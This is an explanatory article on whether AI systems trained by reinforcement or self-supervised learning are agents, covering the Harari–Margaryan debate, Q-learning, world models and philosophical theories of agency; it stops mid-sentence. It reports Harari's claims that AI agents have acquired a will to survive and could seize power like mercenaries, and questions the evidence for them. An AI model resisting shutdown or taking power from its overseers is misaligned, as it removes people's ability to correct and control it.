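# Are AI systems trained by reinforcement or self-supervised learning independent agents?

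## What is disputed when AI is called an agent and not a tool?

In the broadest sense, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. Engineers use the word for almost any device or program that senses its surroundings and responds to them. Philosophers mostly reserve it for beings that act intentionally, for reasons. Companies now sell many artificial intelligence (AI) systems as agents. Writers disagree about whether these systems are agents in the philosophical sense, and whether they could one day take power from people.

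Most of these systems get their abilities from machine learning, in which a program improves at a task by processing data, without a programmer writing out the rules. The two most relevant methods are self-supervised learning, which trains a system to predict one part of its data from another, and reinforcement learning, which scores a system's behaviour with a numerical reward. Developers usually use both to train the systems behind chatbots. Whether either method produces an agent depends on how the method works and on what "agent" means, and people use the word in several senses in the public debate.

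### Harari's claim and Margaryan's reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari is probably the best-known advocate of the view that AI is an agent. He argued for it on *The Daily Show* on 9 September 2024 (TheTVDB, *Yuval Noah Harari*, 2024). Anoush Margaryan, in *AI is not an agent* (2025), quotes his conclusion: "We have created something that can potentially take power away from us." Noema magazine headed its interview with him, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, with a line calling AI "an alien agent".

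At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Harari again argued that AI is an agent and not a tool. He said that AI "can learn and change by itself and make decisions by itself", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He considers a knife a tool because its owner decides whether to cut salad or murder someone with it, and he compared AI to a knife that makes this decision itself. He also told a story, part myth and part history, about Vortigern, king of the Britons, who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and their employers weak and disunited, and took it over. He thinks leaders who plan to have AI fight their wars overlook that the same could happen to them.

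Harari credits AI with less of a mind than the mercenary story suggests. In the same talk, he says that AIs have neither a body nor a mind, that they are obviously not persons, and that there is no evidence they feel anything. He argues that AIs are agents if they can think, and that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already does it better than many people. But a system could be superb at ordering words without having, as the mercenaries did, an aim of its own to pursue against its employer. Harari also claims that AI agents have shown in the last four years that they can acquire a will to survive, which would give them such an aim. That claim needs support from experiments or incidents, and he gives none in the talk.

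He also describes a different danger. The AIs that enter a country will probably be loyal to a corporation or government elsewhere, most likely in China or the United States. A country that loses control this way loses it to other people who use the AI as their tool, rather than to an AI that rebels.

On that point Harari is close to Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, though she wrote to oppose him in a reply that the Oxford Internet Institute published in August 2025. Margaryan calls Harari's statement erroneous and sorts current talk about AI into three pictures, of AI as competitor, as collaborator and as tool. She places Harari with those who see a competitor, a picture she associates with longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) and transhumanism (the programme of enhancing people with technology). She objects that this picture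 treats people as imperfect machines. Citing the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, she also writes that it transfers agency "to those who design and control the machines", although it appears to transfer agency to the machines themselves.

People who call AI a collaborator attribute joint agency to humans and machines. Margaryan thinks they confuse the functioning of an algorithm with agency. She endorses the view that collaboration requires partners of similar status, capable of comparable intentional action and moral responsibility, and that current AI systems are not such partners. In her own view, AI is an advanced tool that should stay under human control and serve human purposes. She says that an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, and that machines are currently incapable of these.

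She does not define the four features, but they closely match the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of human agency. For Bandura, self-reactiveness means regulating one's conduct by one's own standards, and self-reflection means examining one's own thoughts and motives. The essay does not discuss self-correction any more directly than this. If she means what Bandura meant, a program that fixes its errors until it passes somebody else's test does not yet qualify, because the standard is not its own.

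In *Human Capabilities in the Age of AI and Learning Machines*, slides for a seminar in Brussels, Margaryan (2024) maintains that "machines do not learn" and that machine learning is "statistics on data steroids". Programs classify data, compute correlations and predict patterns, while human learning also involves purpose, self-reflection, learning from others and changes in one's whole frame of reference. She quotes the educationist Edmund O'Sullivan and colleagues, who define learning as a lasting shift in consciousness, and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who says a program learns if its measured performance at some class of tasks improves with experience. A chess program that wins more games after practice has learned by Mitchell's definition but not by O'Sullivan's, even if both sides agree on everything that happened inside the program. The slides make a fair case that machine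 learning lacks much of what human learning contains, but they do not show that learning in Mitchell's sense could never produce a system that pursues goals.

The essay also has gaps. Margaryan's word "currently" makes her denial of agency a claim about existing machines, but she reports no test of any. Her demand that AI *should* remain under human control is not evidence that it lacks agency, and someone who believed Harari could make the same demand with more urgency. An idea's popularity among transhumanists also has no bearing on its truth. Her point about power is harder to dismiss, because talk of AI taking power can easily leave out the companies that build, own and run it. She also warns that people may become dependent on AI tools and the logic built into them, and lose some of their own autonomy. She and Harari both think that people could lose power, but they disagree about who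 or what would gain it.

### What "agent" and "tool" mean

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook of the field, defines an agent in the engineering sense as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Actuators can be a robot's motors, or the files a program writes and the messages it sends. Russell and Norvig observe that this definition is broad enough to include a pocket calculator, which can be viewed as choosing to display 4 after someone types 2 + 2, but that viewing it this way doesn't help anyone understand calculators. They offer the concept as an aid to analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

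Industry has not settled on a tighter definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed definitions, found no standard one, and compared two companies' versions. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's wording recalls an older, commercial sense of "agent", as in an estate agent, who works unsupervised but for a client. An agent in this sense who pursued private aims would be doing the job badly.

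In the standard philosophical sense, which owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe's and Donald Davidson's work in the 1950s and 1960s, an agent is something that acts intentionally. For Anscombe, an action is intentional if one can sensibly ask "Why?" and expect a reason, as when a woman opens a window because the room is stuffy and she wants fresh air. Davidson added that the belief and desire that make up the reason must also cause the action. A thermostat that opens a vent at 25 degrees has a cause for moving but, on most views, no reason. Margaryan's four features are more demanding than this standard sense, since a dog digging up a bone plausibly acts on purpose but with little reflection on its motives.

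Some researchers treat agency as a matter of degree. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) lists seven capacities that a system can have to different extents: representing its surroundings, directing itself at goals, attaching expected values to the options, choosing among them, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, checks the dust from time to time and switches itself on when needed has a modest amount of agency, close to that of a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef. Programs that recognise handwritten digits or predict the shapes of proteins do not usually count as agents, since they only predict and categorise. Treating agency as a matter of degree makes the yes-or-no question somewhat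 less contentious, but leaves open how much agency a system would need before Harari's comparison with mercenaries became a good one.

A tool is something that somebody uses for their own purposes. A system can be both a tool and an agent, because "agent" describes how it behaves and "tool" describes whose purposes it serves. For example, a farmer uses a sheepdog to move sheep, and the dog still watches the flock, picks its path and adjusts when a ewe bolts.

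### Two kinds of autonomy

Harari's "by itself" is also ambiguous. A system has operational autonomy when it carries out a task without human intervention. It has autonomy of goals when it sets or revises the goals and standards it acts on, and not only the means. Lassiter and Bent mean operational autonomy when they define autonomy as a capacity to operate without external guidance.

A driverless taxi has a great deal of operational autonomy but no autonomy of goals. As Chai and Railton point out, the passenger names a destination but could not specify every action on the way. In an emergency the car must react before anyone could consult a human controller. They see the same division in current AI agents generally, where people supply most of the goals and the system is free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. They limit this observation to the present, and their idea of agency does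 not require goals to come from outside, since animals and people revise their ends as well as their means. People did not choose their starting point either; genes and upbringing supplied it. If autonomy of goals required choosing one's starting point, nobody would have it, so it should mean the ability to revise what one began with.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached championship strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and came up with entirely novel moves. Chai and Railton treat this as a link between learning and autonomy. That seems right for strategy, but the rules of the game still determined what counted as a win.

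Operational autonomy is enough to create some dangers. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), a review of agent products and research, concludes that risks to people increase as users cede more control to a system. For example, a self-driving taxi can kill someone by misjudging a junction even when it is heading to the correct address.

### Agency, independence and power

Whether an AI system is an agent, whether it is independent and whether it could take power are separate questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others. A robot vacuum cleaner is an agent in the engineering sense, but it is not independent, because its maker set its purpose. A prisoner in solitary confinement is an agent in every sense and independent in her goals, but she has no means of taking power over anybody. Suppose that a welfare office adopts a scoring formula and stops training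 its staff to question the results, until no official can explain why a claim failed. The officials have lost control of the decisions, even though the formula has no goals and is not an agent in any useful sense.

Whether a system could take power also depends on what accounts, money and machines it can reach, how readily people defer to it, and whether somebody can still switch it off. These facts are outside the system, so no definition of "agent" settles them.

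### Networks, weights, training and use

The claim that AI can "learn and change by itself" is partly about how AI works. A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function to the next layer. The network takes in text or an image as numbers and outputs a prediction or a choice of action. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of weights or more. Programmers do not set these weights by hand. The network starts from scratch, as Chai and Railton describe, and a generic learning procedure shapes it using large amounts of data. Because it has layers, the network can learn patterns among patterns, some of which work rather like categories.

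Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights by small amounts to reduce error. In the smallest possible case, the network has one weight, say 0.5, and multiplies its input by it. For the input 2 it outputs 1, while the correct answer in the training data is 3. Squaring the difference gives an error of 4. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, and the minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the error. The training program increases the weight by a small fraction of the slope's size, here 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, to 0.9. The output rises to 1.8 and the error falls to 1.44. One more step takes the weight to 1.14 and the output to 2.28. Full-scale training uses this method, called gradient descent, to adjust all the weights together over vast numbers of examples. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of a correct answer and adjusts the weights to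 make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The claim that an AI system learns "by itself" is partly true. No person picks the individual weights, and developers often cannot say what a given weight contributes. But developers do choose the data, the measure of error or reward, and when training stops.

Once training ends, developers usually fix the weights and run the same network for everyone. When a user corrects an ordinary chatbot, the correction becomes part of the text that the network processes next. This can change the next answer, but it doesn't change the weights, and it has no further effect unless the surrounding software stores it. Developers may later train a new version on such conversations, and some systems, including many recommendation engines, keep adjusting their weights while people use them.

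## How do reinforcement learning and self-supervised learning work?

Gradient descent reduces a measure of error, and training methods differ mainly in where that measure comes from. In supervised learning it comes from people, who collect examples and label each one with the correct answer. AlexNet, a network that made a large advance in image recognition in 2012, learned this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. The training program gave it a picture of a panda, for example, compared its output with the label "panda", adjusted the weights and moved on to another picture. The philosopher Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, points out that the feedback specifies the correct output for the input the network has just processed, and that the output has no effect on later inputs. If AlexNet mistook the panda for a badger, the next picture would be the same as if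 it had been right.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is for problems where nobody has a set of correct answers but somebody can score the results. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) says that scoring results is usually easier than providing correct answers. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can see who won a game, but even a grandmaster couldn't label the best move in every position.

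The learning system interacts with an environment, which may be a game, a simulation or a real room with a robot in it. At each step the system receives the state, a description of the current situation, and produces an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward, a single number that can be positive, negative or zero. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each state. It can be a lookup table for a small problem, but is usually a neural network for a large one.

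In reinforcement learning, researchers call the learning system the "agent", which is only an engineering label. The field has a standard mathematical model of the environment, the Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has no comparable standard model of an agent.

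Real systems often cannot observe the full state. A chess program receives the whole board as input, but a robot in a maze receives only what its camera picks up, and two corridors can look identical even though the robot should turn left in one and right in the other. The robot needs some memory of what it has passed, so engineers let its policy depend on past observations as well as the current one.

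Training looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), illustrates its effect with γ set at 0.99. A final reward of 1 counts as 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, if it takes 15 steps to reach and as 0.84 if it takes 17, so training slightly favours the quicker route. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts. A discount factor of 0.99 also amounts to assuming a 1 per cent chance, at every step, that the interaction is about to end.

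Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of an action, written Q(s, a), which is the return the system can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An action's value differs from its reward. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, Julia Haas explains the difference with a cup of coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans is not, but grinding still has value because it is a necessary step in making the coffee. This is instrumental value, the value an action has because of what it makes possible later.

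### A worked example of Q-learning

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins devised in 1989, starts with arbitrary estimates of Q and corrects them after every step:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest current estimate for any action available there. The learning rate η (eta) sets how much each correction changes the estimate. The expression in square brackets, the temporal-difference error, is the difference between the old estimate and one based on slightly more information. Haas compares this to weather forecasting. If Monday's forecast gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60 per cent, a forecaster can adjust Monday's method to give a lower chance without waiting to see whether it rains on Saturday.

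In a simple example, an environment has two states. In state 1 the program can "take", which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or "walk", which gives a reward of 0 and leads to state 2. In state 2 it can "open", which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and all estimates start at 0.

Suppose the program walks and then opens. Walking gives no reward and leads to state 2, where the only action has an estimate of 0, so Q(1, walk) stays at 0. Opening gives a reward of 10, so Q(2, open) rises to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. The second update includes no future value because the episode is over.

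In a second episode the program walks and opens again. Walking still earns no reward, but it now leads to a state with an estimate of 5, so Q(1, walk) becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25. Q(2, open) rises to 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5. The estimate for walking is already higher than 1, the most that "take" can be worth. After a third episode Q(1, walk) is 4.5, and with more practice it approaches 9, which is the reward of 10 discounted by one step.

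The estimate for walking rose, even though walking itself earned no reward, because the update passed credit back from the action that did. In a longer chain of actions, the credit would move back one more step with each repetition. In this way, a system can learn to give up an immediate gain for a larger one later without anybody labelling the better choice.

The result depends on numbers the developer picked. With a discount factor of 0.05 instead of 0.9, walking would be worth at most 0.5, and the same procedure would teach the program to take the reward of 1 and stop. The two choices are worth the same at a discount factor of 0.1.

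It also depends on which actions the program tries. If it had started with "take", its estimate for that action would have risen to 0.5 while the one for walking stayed at 0, and a program that always chose the action with the highest estimate would have kept taking 1 for ever. Developers therefore make the program explore. In a common scheme, it chooses at random a tenth of the time, so with two actions it tries the one with the lower estimate about 5 per cent of the time. More exploration makes the program more likely to discover better policies, but too much wastes time on actions it has already found to be poor.

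In a simpler kind of problem, called a contextual bandit after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, the system's choice affects the reward but not what comes next. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a system that chooses which advert to put on a web page and gets a reward when the visitor clicks. In the usual model of this problem, the choice of advert doesn't affect which visitor and page come next. In full reinforcement learning, actions also change the situations that the system meets later.

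### From tables to neural networks

The example needs a table with three entries. A video game has far more possible screens than any table could hold, so the program must estimate values for screens it hasn't encountered. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN (deep Q-network) did this with a neural network that took in the pixels of Atari games and estimated a value for each joystick action. The game score supplied the reward. Butlin recounts that DQN reached human-level performance on these games, although its developers trained it separately on each one and it lost its skill at one game when they trained it on another. DQN was never given the true value of any action, and the score often doesn't change until some time after an essential move, so the network learned the move's value as in the table example, by comparing successive estimates.

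DQN has no separate policy. It estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest one. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The program runs the current policy, records the return, and changes the weights to make actions more likely if their returns were better than usual and less likely if they were worse. Suppose that in the example above the policy walks half the time and takes half the time, and always opens when it can. Walking returns 9 and taking returns 1, so the average is 5. The program raises the probability of walking, which returns 4 more than the average, and lowers the probability of taking, which returns 4 less.

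Without subtracting the average, learning can be very slow, because returns vary a great deal from one episode to the next, even under the same policy. Many systems train a second network, the critic, to estimate the usual return in each state. The policy network is then called the actor, and the combination is an actor-critic method. Policy gradients are also convenient for robots, whose actions are often continuous quantities such as the angle of a joint. A policy network can output an angle directly, while Q-learning would have to search all possible angles for the one with the highest value.

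### Learning with and without a model

DQN and a basic policy-gradient method are model-free. They learn how good each action is, or which action to take, without learning to predict how the environment will respond. A model-based method also uses a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward for any action, to compare possible courses of action before trying them.

In the two-state example, a model-based program could record after a single episode of walking and opening that "walk" leads to state 2 and that "open" gives a reward of 10 there. It could then immediately calculate a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 for walking, while Q-learning would still have 0. In practice, model-free methods may need a huge number of trials, which is tolerable in a video game but a problem with a real robot that wears out and breaks things. However, a planner that relies on a wrong model will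 choose bad actions.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes between methods that learn a model from data and methods that use a model already known. Board games belong to the second group because the rules state what each move does. AlphaZero used the rules of chess and Go as its model. Its network took in a position and output a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before every move, a search program used these outputs to explore promising lines of play several moves ahead, and it usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the moves the search had favoured, and its estimates closer to the actual results of the games. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's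 earlier program from 2016, had begun with supervised learning on games between human players, a stage that AlphaZero skipped.

### Who writes the reward

In machine learning, the reward is "simply designed by the researcher", as Haas puts it, to communicate what the system should achieve. Animals, she writes, have no outside party to award them points, so biologists have to explain how a taste or an embrace comes to count as a reward at all.

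Textbooks differ on where they show the reward coming from. Haas describes it as passing from the environment to the agent, while Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* draws an agent that computes its own rewards by comparing its situation with an internal goal. The two descriptions differ only in where they draw the boundary between agent and environment. Computing its own rewards doesn't mean a system judges itself by its own standards, because people wrote the code that makes the comparison and chose the goal or the procedure that generates goals. Developers can also train a separate network to produce the reward, as they often do for language models, in which case they choose that network's training data.

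Writing a reward that captures what its author wants is difficult, partly for mathematical reasons. Much of the field assumes the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. Abel and colleagues, drawing on earlier proofs, point out that this holds only for preferences that meet five conditions. One is completeness, which requires that any two outcomes be either ranked or tied. Someone who thinks a walk on the beach can't be compared with a good breakfast, or justice with happiness, cannot express that view as an ordinary reward. Some attitudes to risk can't be expressed this way either. Abel and colleagues would keep using rewards, which have served the field very well, but they want designers to notice what they give up when they turn a purpose into one number.

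Abel and colleagues also criticise the habit of treating learning as a search that can stop once it finds a solution. Most of the systems described so far fit that pattern. Abel and colleagues would like more work on systems that keep adapting. Such systems would keep changing their behaviour after release, though by default they would still adapt to a signal that their developers had set up.

### Learning by predicting text

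Self-supervised learning also uses no human labels, but it has correct answers, which come from the data itself. The training program hides part of each example, the network predicts the hidden part, and the program compares the prediction with the original.

For a large language model, the hidden part is whatever comes next. Software first divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in the tokens up to some point and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The token that actually follows serves as the label. Van Duijn and colleagues call this autoregressive learning and class it as a form of self-supervised learning. A passage of 1,000 tokens provides 999 predictions to train on without anyone labelling them, so developers can use more text than any team of people could label.

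The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a single prediction it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token:

loss = −ln p(true token)

Suppose the text reads "The kettle is on the stove", and the network has processed everything before the last word. If it gives "stove" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The training program adjusts the weights a little, and if the probability then rises to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51. The loss would be 0 at a probability of 1 and 4.6 at a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The program averages the loss over many tokens and reduces that average by gradient descent.

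The average loss cannot usually reach 0, because text is not fully predictable. In a long record of fair coin tosses, for example, "The coin came up" precedes "heads" half the time and "tails" the other half. A network that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, and no network can do better without memorising the record. One that gives "heads" a probability of 0.9 has a low loss on half the lines but a high loss on the rest, for an average of 1.20. The average loss is therefore lowest when the probabilities match how often things occur in the data, whether or not the likeliest text is true or useful.

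Learning to predict words is useful for more than guessing them, because the network also learns which words are alike. Van Duijn and colleagues give an example from word counts: in one collection of text, "cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" only twice, and "strawberry" has a similar pattern. A network can predict neighbouring words more efficiently if it represents "cherry" and "strawberry" by similar lists of numbers, and training pushes it to do so even though no label marks either word as a fruit. Early systems gave each word one fixed list, so "bank" had the same numbers whether it meant the side of a river or a place that holds money. Newer networks compute a new list each time a word appears, based on the surrounding words.

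In masked prediction, another form of self-supervised learning, the training program hides tokens throughout a passage and the network predicts them from the words on both sides. Google's BERT, released in 2018, learned mainly this way. It was good at classifying and searching text but less suited to writing it, because a model writing new text has no later words to draw on.

### Predicting images and video

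Networks can be trained the same way on images, with patches in place of words. The training program hides some patches of a photograph, and the network fills in the missing pixels from the rest. In video, the program can hide a patch across several frames, so the network needs information about how things move to fill it in.

Predicting every pixel has a drawback because much of the detail in a scene, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, can't be inferred from the rest of the clip. In *V-JEPA 2* (short for video joint-embedding predictive architecture), Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, avoided this by having their system predict a summary of the hidden part. An encoder network turns the patches of a video into lists of numbers called representations, and a predictor network estimates the representations of the hidden patches from the visible ones.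 The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as a move from reconstructing every detail to learning which aspects of the future are predictable.

With this approach, an encoder could make the predictions perfect but useless by turning every patch into the same list of numbers. To prevent this, the training program computes the target representations with a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a running average of the main encoder's past weights. Gradient descent doesn't adjust this copy directly, so the main encoder can't easily lower its error by making all the targets the same.

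V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video. To test what it had learned, Assran and colleagues fixed its weights and trained a small extra network on labelled kitchen videos to predict what the cook would do one second later. The correct action was among the top five predictions 39.7 per cent of the time, averaged over actions, against 27.6 per cent for the best earlier system. Accuracy fell when the system had to predict further ahead.

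The researchers selected the system's training data, though the word "self-supervised" can suggest that such a system learns from raw data without human guidance. They chose five sources, decided how often to draw on each, and filtered the largest, a collection of YouTube videos, to resemble several existing datasets, most of them of people performing actions. In a comparison on a smaller version of the network, filtering raised average accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

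### Why prediction differs in training and in use

During ordinary training, a language model's predictions do not change what it processes next. If it gives most of its probability to "table" where the text has "stove", the training program computes the loss and then includes "stove" in the context for the next prediction. Engineers call this teacher forcing. The text is fixed before training begins. A reinforcement learning program, by contrast, generates its data as it goes along. If its policy always chooses "take" in the two-state example, it never reaches state 2 and learns nothing about it.

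When people use the model, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, since there is no original text to supply the next word. It then adds the token to the input and runs the network again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 rounds. Each chosen token becomes part of every later input. If the software picks "table" early on, the model continues a text about a kettle on a table. A factual mistake can also affect what follows, because the most likely continuation of a text that contains an error is often consistent with the error.

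During training, the next-token loss scores each of the network's predictions separately. When the same network is in use, its outputs affect its later inputs, but the loss does not score the longer-term results of this feedback. This difference matters when deciding whether a pure predictor is an agent.

### A predictor inside a planner

A network that predicts video can help control a robot if engineers add software that uses the predictions to choose actions. A predictor used this way is called a world model because it estimates what would happen if the robot took a given action. V-JEPA 2 is a good example because its training involved no reward at any stage.

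After training on internet video, Assran and colleagues kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. People had steered the arm by remote control, and the recordings included both failures and successes. The researchers gave the predictor no information about which attempts had succeeded or what the operators had been trying to do. Each action was a list of seven numbers describing how the gripper moved, turned, and opened or closed between two frames. The predictor learned to estimate the representation of the next frame from the current frame and an action.

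A person gives the arm a goal by supplying a photograph of the desired result, which the encoder turns into a representation. The planner then proposes many random actions, and the predictor estimates the outcome of each. The planner keeps the actions whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, proposes similar ones, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out the best action, moving at most about 13 centimetres, then the camera takes a new picture and planning starts again. In the researchers' timing test, the planner tried 800 actions in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds per movement. Another world model, which generated full video, took four minutes.

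Assran and colleagues tried this on arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten trials of each task per laboratory. The arm always reached a target position. It picked up a cup in 65 per cent of trials and a box in 25 per cent, and it moved a cup to a new place in 80 per cent. Octo, a system trained to imitate human operators, succeeded in 15 per cent of trials on each cup task. The samples are small, and people helped more than the phrase "without any task-specific training" might suggest. For the moving tasks, the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs as well as the final one, and the software switched between them after a set number of steps. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

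Planning further ahead is harder because the system has to use its own predictions as inputs, and their errors accumulate. Some developers therefore don't rely on teacher forcing alone, and also feed predictions back during training. V-JEPA 2's robot predictor was trained this way over two steps. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion weights on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. They found that two steps were too few for tasks such as reaching around an obstacle, where smaller networks often beat larger ones. When they increased this to ten steps late in training, performance improved steadily with the amount of computation. Even then, the network's predictions changed only its own later inputs within a short sequence, not the recorded actions or the frames it had to predict.

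Given only a photograph of the final result, the largest RoboJEPA network succeeded in 67 per cent of trials at grasping, 50 per cent at lifting and 27 per cent at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. The tests differ too much from those of V-JEPA 2 for a direct comparison, but the last figure suggests that much of V-JEPA 2's success depended on the intermediate photographs it was given.

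Distance to the goal is also a poor guide when the robot must first do something that seems to lead away from the goal. In *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026), one task required a robot to move a cup out of the way before it could open a drawer. Across six tasks, several of this kind, V-JEPA 2's planner succeeded in only 24 of 120 trials. A new planner built on the same world model succeeded in 26 at first and 64 after practising on the robot. Moving the cup, like "walk" in the Q-learning example, is valuable only for what it makes possible.

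A better way of scoring predicted outcomes can also help. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) reports that a planner using V-JEPA 2's encoder completed 85 of 100 robot trials from a goal photograph after additional training on 200 recordings from the same robot, compared with 60 for a planner that measured distance. The first planner completed 94 when an operator typed an instruction instead, and each round of planning took 1.2 seconds.

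In all these systems, the predictor has no preference among outcomes. If the planner is given a different photograph, the same weights will guide the arm to a different result. The goal comes from outside, as a photograph or typed instruction, and the planner's scoring rule uses it to choose an action. Only the combination of predictor, planner and goal behaves in a goal-directed way, so anyone who claims that a self-supervised system is an agent has to specify whether they mean the predictor or the whole machine.

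### The three methods compared

Butlin compares only supervised and reinforcement learning, but his two features, the content of the feedback and the effect of outputs on later inputs, can also be applied to self-supervised learning. The table describes training, but in use, a network of any of the three kinds can become part of a loop if engineers connect its outputs to its inputs.

| Method | What the feedback contains | Do outputs affect later inputs in training? | What counts as success |
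|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | The correct answer for each input, from a human label | No | Correct answers on new examples |
| Self-supervised learning | The hidden or next part of the data itself | Usually no; some world models practise on their own predictions for a few steps | Accurate predictions on new data |
| Reinforcement learning | A number that scores what happened, without showing the best action | Yes, because actions change the states that follow | A high total reward over a whole episode or a long run |

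## Does learning from reward make a system an agent?

Reinforcement learning researchers call their systems agents by convention, and some philosophers think the word is accurate. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Chandra Sripada calls reinforcement learning algorithms the basis for agency in artificial systems. Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning are not. He uses "agent" in a minimal sense, which separates the simplest agents from non-agents and doesn't require making plans, feeling emotions or reflecting on motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beings can apparently be agents even if they are incapable of intentional action, which is the mark of agency on the standard view.

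### Dretske's theory of action

Butlin starts from a theory that the philosopher Fred Dretske developed in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and several articles. For Dretske, an action is behaviour governed by thought, and thought comes to govern behaviour through learning. For example, a bird pecks at various things as it explores. When red pellets are in front of it, its visual system enters a particular state. The pellets taste good, so the bird learns to peck when it is in that state. It learns this partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present; if the state had occurred with gravel instead, pecking would have brought no reward. Dretske thinks that from then on the state represents red pellets and amounts to a simple belief that they are there.

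An output is an action if the system learns to produce it when in an internal state that correlates with a feature of the environment, and if it learns this partly because of that correlation.

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses a thermostat to explain how a belief is supposed to cause behaviour when nerves and muscles already produce the movement. When the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the thermostat turns on the heater. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because somebody wired it that way, and Dretske calls this a structuring cause. He thinks beliefs explain behaviour as structuring causes. A biologist could trace the signals from the bird's eye to its beak without mentioning the pellets, but would have to mention them to explain why those signals came to produce pecking.

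On Dretske's theory, the state represents red pellets only once it has come to cause pecking. Ludwig objects that what the state represents therefore can't explain how it came to cause pecking, and that only its earlier correlation with the pellets can. This is a serious problem for a theory of belief, but less of one for a theory of agency, which could rely on just the correlation and the learning.

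The learning condition excludes the thermostat and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Both have internal states that track their surroundings and cause an output, but neither learned the connection. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked why learning should matter so much, when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection. Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that learning matters because an agent must control its behaviour, so the mechanism that produces the behaviour must be its own, and an agent makes the mechanism its own by finding out what works.

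Räz illustrates this with a simple program that defends a line against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the program has to learn from reward which arrow goes with which direction. Its designers hand over some control as it learns, because they did not decide how it would respond to each arrow. But they did decide that blocking the attacker would earn a reward, so at most the program came to own its means, not its goal.

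### Butlin's objection and his own conditions

Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions for agency are too easy to meet, because the image classifier AlexNet meets them. After training, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes AlexNet to give the label "panda" a high probability. Training preserved the weights responsible because of that correlation. Under Dretske's conditions, AlexNet is therefore an agent, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. Its function is to classify pictures, but a heart also has a function and is not an agent.

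Dretske would not have considered AlexNet an agent either. He argued in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks in his 1988 book.

Butlin's alternative, which he calls the instrumental view, has two conditions. An entity is an agent if and only if:

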